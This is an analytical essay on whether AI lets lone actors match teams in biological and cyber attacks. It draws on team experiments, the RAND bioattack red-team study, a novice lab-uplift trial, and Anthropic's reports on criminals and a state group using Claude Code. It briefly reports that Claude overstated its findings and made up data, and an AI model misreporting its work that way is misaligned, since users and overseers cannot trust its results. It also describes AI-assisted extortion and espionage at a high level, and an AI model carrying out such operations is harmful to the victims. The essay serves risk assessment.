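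The experiment is an imperfect guide to how a criminal team would perform. Nobody in a pair had to worry about being betrayed. If one member didn't turn up, the researchers moved the other to working alone, so the results for pairs leave out the effect of an unreliable partner. Both features probably make pairs look more effective than they would be in a real criminal team. But the pairs were colleagues who hardly knew each other and worked together for one day, and a pair that had worked together for a year might do much better.

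The judges also scored how practical each proposal was, and these scores did not differ significantly between the groups, even though AI gave people better ideas.

Patience might determine whether lone actors finish a long project, and one minor result is relevant to it. People who worked alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than pairs who worked without it (0.46 against 0.27). A chatbot may therefore provide some of the encouragement that a teammate would, but feeling better during one day of work is weak evidence that someone would persevere for months.

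### Groups with an AI member

Two later experiments kept groups at three members but made some of the members AIs. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) recruited 224 students and compared 30 groups of three people with 67 groups of two people and one AI. The AI was agreeable in some groups and challenged what people said in others. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also included groups of one person and two AIs. In both experiments, the participants didn't know that a teammate might be an AI.

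Keeping team size fixed, with the AI counted as a member, is a good way to study the effects of replacing a person with AI. But nobody in either experiment worked alone without AI, so neither has an equivalent of the lone actor's baseline. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* also surveyed participants on how safe they felt speaking up and how satisfied they were with the teamwork, which matters more to an employer than to someone estimating what three people can achieve.

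An AI member can also make a group perform worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) in which the AI was better than people at the task, yet teams did worse after it joined because trust and coordination suffered. If the same happened in a small cell that replaced a member with a model, the cell would lose some trust and coordination as well as that member's skills.

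There is less research on larger groups. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews research on human-AI teams in games, aviation, disaster response and other settings. Many of the teams it lists have only one or two people working with one or two AI systems. Teams of this size are useful for comparing a lone actor with a pair, but they do not show how much AI would add to a group of ten.

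### A biology trial with teams and one with individuals

For their RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small groups playing attackers to plan a biological attack within seven weeks, with each member working at most 80 hours. Some groups could use a chatbot as well as the internet, but their plans were not significantly more workable than those of the other groups.

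Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts 15 groups of three in the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues and warns against treating its findings as conclusive. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested early chatbots, but its use of groups is still instructive. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to who was in each group, and with so few groups, one outstanding member could easily matter more than the chatbot. The groups also had a mixture of skills. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped individuals, but its help to pairs with mixed skills was too small to distinguish from chance. The RAND result therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot would have helped somebody working alone.

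Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested individuals in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial of 153 novices that Transformer's article mentioned. In the summer of 2025, participants spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

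The researchers blocked email and messaging to keep participants working alone, and let them read online forums but not post on them. They offered training in safety and chatbot use, but none in the laboratory work itself. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so the trial is a fairly good match for the lone novice in developers' thresholds.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the project. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to show whether AI helped. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates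 observed, the trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

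People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but they didn't finish the core tasks more often. Getting further is of little use to a lone actor who still fails. It could be much more useful to a team, because a novice who gets most of the way leaves less for a skilled teammate to do, and that could be enough for the team to succeed.

This may also be the novice trial that Google DeepMind cited in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, since the Frontier Model Forum partly funded both and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. If so, the novices in the trial Google DeepMind cited worked alone, and the results offer little reassurance about the groups that "low to medium resourced actors" might include.

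### What a trial of individuals shows about groups

Anthropic's phrase "individuals or groups" is best read as covering a model that helps either. If a trial shows that lone novices gain a lot, the model has crossed the threshold and testing groups is unnecessary. If lone novices gain little, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, groups could still gain more, as the team did in Case B of the calculation. This trial is therefore better evidence about thresholds that describe one person, such as G42's and Amazon's, than about Anthropic's or Meta's.

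Conversely, a model that adds little to a group with varied skills can still greatly help a lone actor. A null result from a trial of groups, like RAND's, therefore couldn't show that a model was below Anthropic's threshold.

If a team with AI can't finish a project, one of its members, with the same AI, time and money, almost certainly couldn't finish it alone, unless the team's members got in one another's way. Uplift measured for teams doesn't show the uplift for individuals, or vice versa, because the baselines differ. RAND's groups wrote plans and didn't attempt the work, so their results don't show what a team would fail to do in practice.

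The figures from Hong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much headcount alone might matter. If three novices without AI each attempt the core tasks separately, and each has a 6.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18.5%, or 2.8 times as high. Even without cooperation, adding two people helps more in this example than AI appeared to help on a typical task.

The same arithmetic shows that a group gains less than an individual from AI help with an easy task and more from help with a hard one. On growing cells, AI raised an individual's chance of success by about 13 percentage points. For three people working separately, it would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 91% to 97%, or 6 points. If a better model doubled an individual's chance of completing the core tasks from 6.6% to 13.2%, the chance for a group of three would rise from 18.5% to about 35%,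 or 16 points.

Real teams would also cooperate, and only a trial can show how the benefits and drawbacks of cooperation balance out. The most useful design would combine the two best studies by assigning novices to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on harmless laboratory tasks.

Such a trial would take a lot of participants' time. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or nearly 23,000 hours in total. At the same attendance, the combined trial would need 450 people and about 67,000 hours, with 75 individuals in each of two conditions and 75 pairs in each of the other two. Fewer pairs might be enough, because teams would probably succeed more often than individuals, which would make differences easier to detect.

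### One operator and seventeen organizations

Evidence from real crimes avoids the artificial conditions of a trial but lacks a comparison group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands were mostly between $75,000 and $500,000.

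Anthropic concluded that a single operator with AI "can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". It described the model as both adviser and active participant, but didn't estimate how much of the work the model did. The AI carried out parts of the intrusions, analysed the stolen data, and helped decide how much to demand and how to word the threats. In an ordinary gang, several people might do those jobs.

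The case has three weaknesses as evidence about headcount. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knew that the operator had no accomplices, and it banned "accounts", which could belong to one person or several. It also doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the known impact is the number of organizations attacked, not the money made. Finally, the operator gave the model written instructions about preferred methods and so evidently knew something about the trade, which makes the case better evidence that AI can replace a skilled criminal's helpers than that it can replace the skill.

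In another case from the same report, North Korean workers use AI to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government. Anthropic says they appear unable to do basic technical tasks without AI, although such workers used to need years of training. They already had an organization behind them but lacked skill. AI allowed the government to use less qualified workers, but it didn't replace any of them.

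### A state group and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September and disclosed in November. Anthropic believes a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against dozens of organizations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, the company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work while people supervised. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

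These figures measure shares of work and decisions rather than numbers of people. Converted into headcount in the same way as Google DeepMind's cost estimates, they would imply that one or two people could do the work of ten. But Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of activity and the number of requests, and a model can make thousands of requests that a competent person wouldn't have needed. The model's share of activity could therefore be much higher than its share of useful labour. The estimate also leaves out strategic work, such as choosing the targets.

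Security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's announcement. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic hadn't published any of the digital traces that would let others recognize the attacks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubts that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else does. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to a US senator's alarm by telling him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

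Beaumont's complaint is the most serious for questions about team size, because outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 percent figure. Tentler's doubt is reasonable but less damaging, since a determined attacker can keep trying until a request gets through. LeCun's remark is about Anthropic's motives. The company benefits when people take AI risks seriously, but it also had to admit that criminals and spies were using its product, and LeCun worked for a competitor.

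Another reason for caution is that Claude, by Anthropic's own account, often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Someone with enough skill to notice had to check the results. The state group presumably had such people, but a beginner trying the same thing alone might have spent much of their time following false leads.

Even if the percentage is right, the campaign shows that AI can take over much of the labour in an organization that already had skill, money and government backing. It provides little evidence about what an isolated person could do.

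### Individual operators by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. Its examples are a politically motivated hacker, several people seeking money and a state spy. Each of them attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

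The company now regards an attack's sophistication as a poor guide to who is behind it. If it is right, investigators can no longer infer from an operation's quality that a large team carried it out, and a developer can't rule out a lone actor just because a task looks too big for one person.

The report gives better evidence of how much of the work AI did than of how many people were involved. In one case, an affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. But Anthropic writes about the affiliate as if it were one person in one sentence and uses "operators" in the next. It also thinks the ShinyHunters affiliates belong to the same overall operation, despite their separate tools and methods. Some of these apparent individuals may therefore have had suppliers, buyers or advisers, as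 lone actors often do.

Anthropic says that the cases are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. It tries to judge uplift by how much faster, wider and deeper the attacks became with AI. But it can't observe the same criminals working without AI, and it doesn't see those who used AI and failed. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse involved models somewhat weaker than the company's strongest.

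### From screens to laboratories

A model can produce product proposals and cyberattacks itself because the finished work consists of text, code or commands. At Procter & Gamble, many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. A weapons project requires laboratory work, where a model can only tell a person what to do.

A failed attempt is also a much smaller setback on a computer. Somebody who tries to extort money from seventeen organizations can ignore the ones that resist, because several successes may be enough. A person making a physical weapon needs every task to go right and has to repeat the work by hand after each failure, which uses up materials and takes days. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had unlimited attempts and a fully equipped laboratory, but about 19 in 20 didn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

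The participants' opinions are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over time, confidence in AI fell among participants with access to it and rose among those without. Greater use of AI also didn't predict success at growing cells.

There are reasons not to rely too much on this difference. Over half of the people without AI learned to grow cells with no teacher, more than the researchers had expected for a skill people usually learn from a mentor. The practical knowledge that is supposed to be a barrier to lone beginners may therefore be easier to acquire than experts think, at least for some tasks. The study also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors, warn that connecting models to automated laboratory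 equipment could have larger effects, and caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Their trial was also easier than a real project because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real lone actor would have to do all of this, probably in secret. Members of a team could divide the purchasing, premises and laboratory work among themselves. A model could help a lone actor with planning, but it couldn't do tasks such as signing for a delivery.

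The evidence that AI can replace a colleague is strongest for those who contribute ideas, background knowledge or routine computer work. It is weaker for those who judge whether an idea is good, and weakest for those who work with their hands. A lone beginner with AI is therefore a less likely danger in biology than in cybercrime. There is more reason to worry about two or three people with laboratory training who lack one kind of knowledge, but none of these experiments tested such a group. The Procter & Gamble experiment paired people with complementary skills but involved no physical work, and the novices in the laboratory worked alone.
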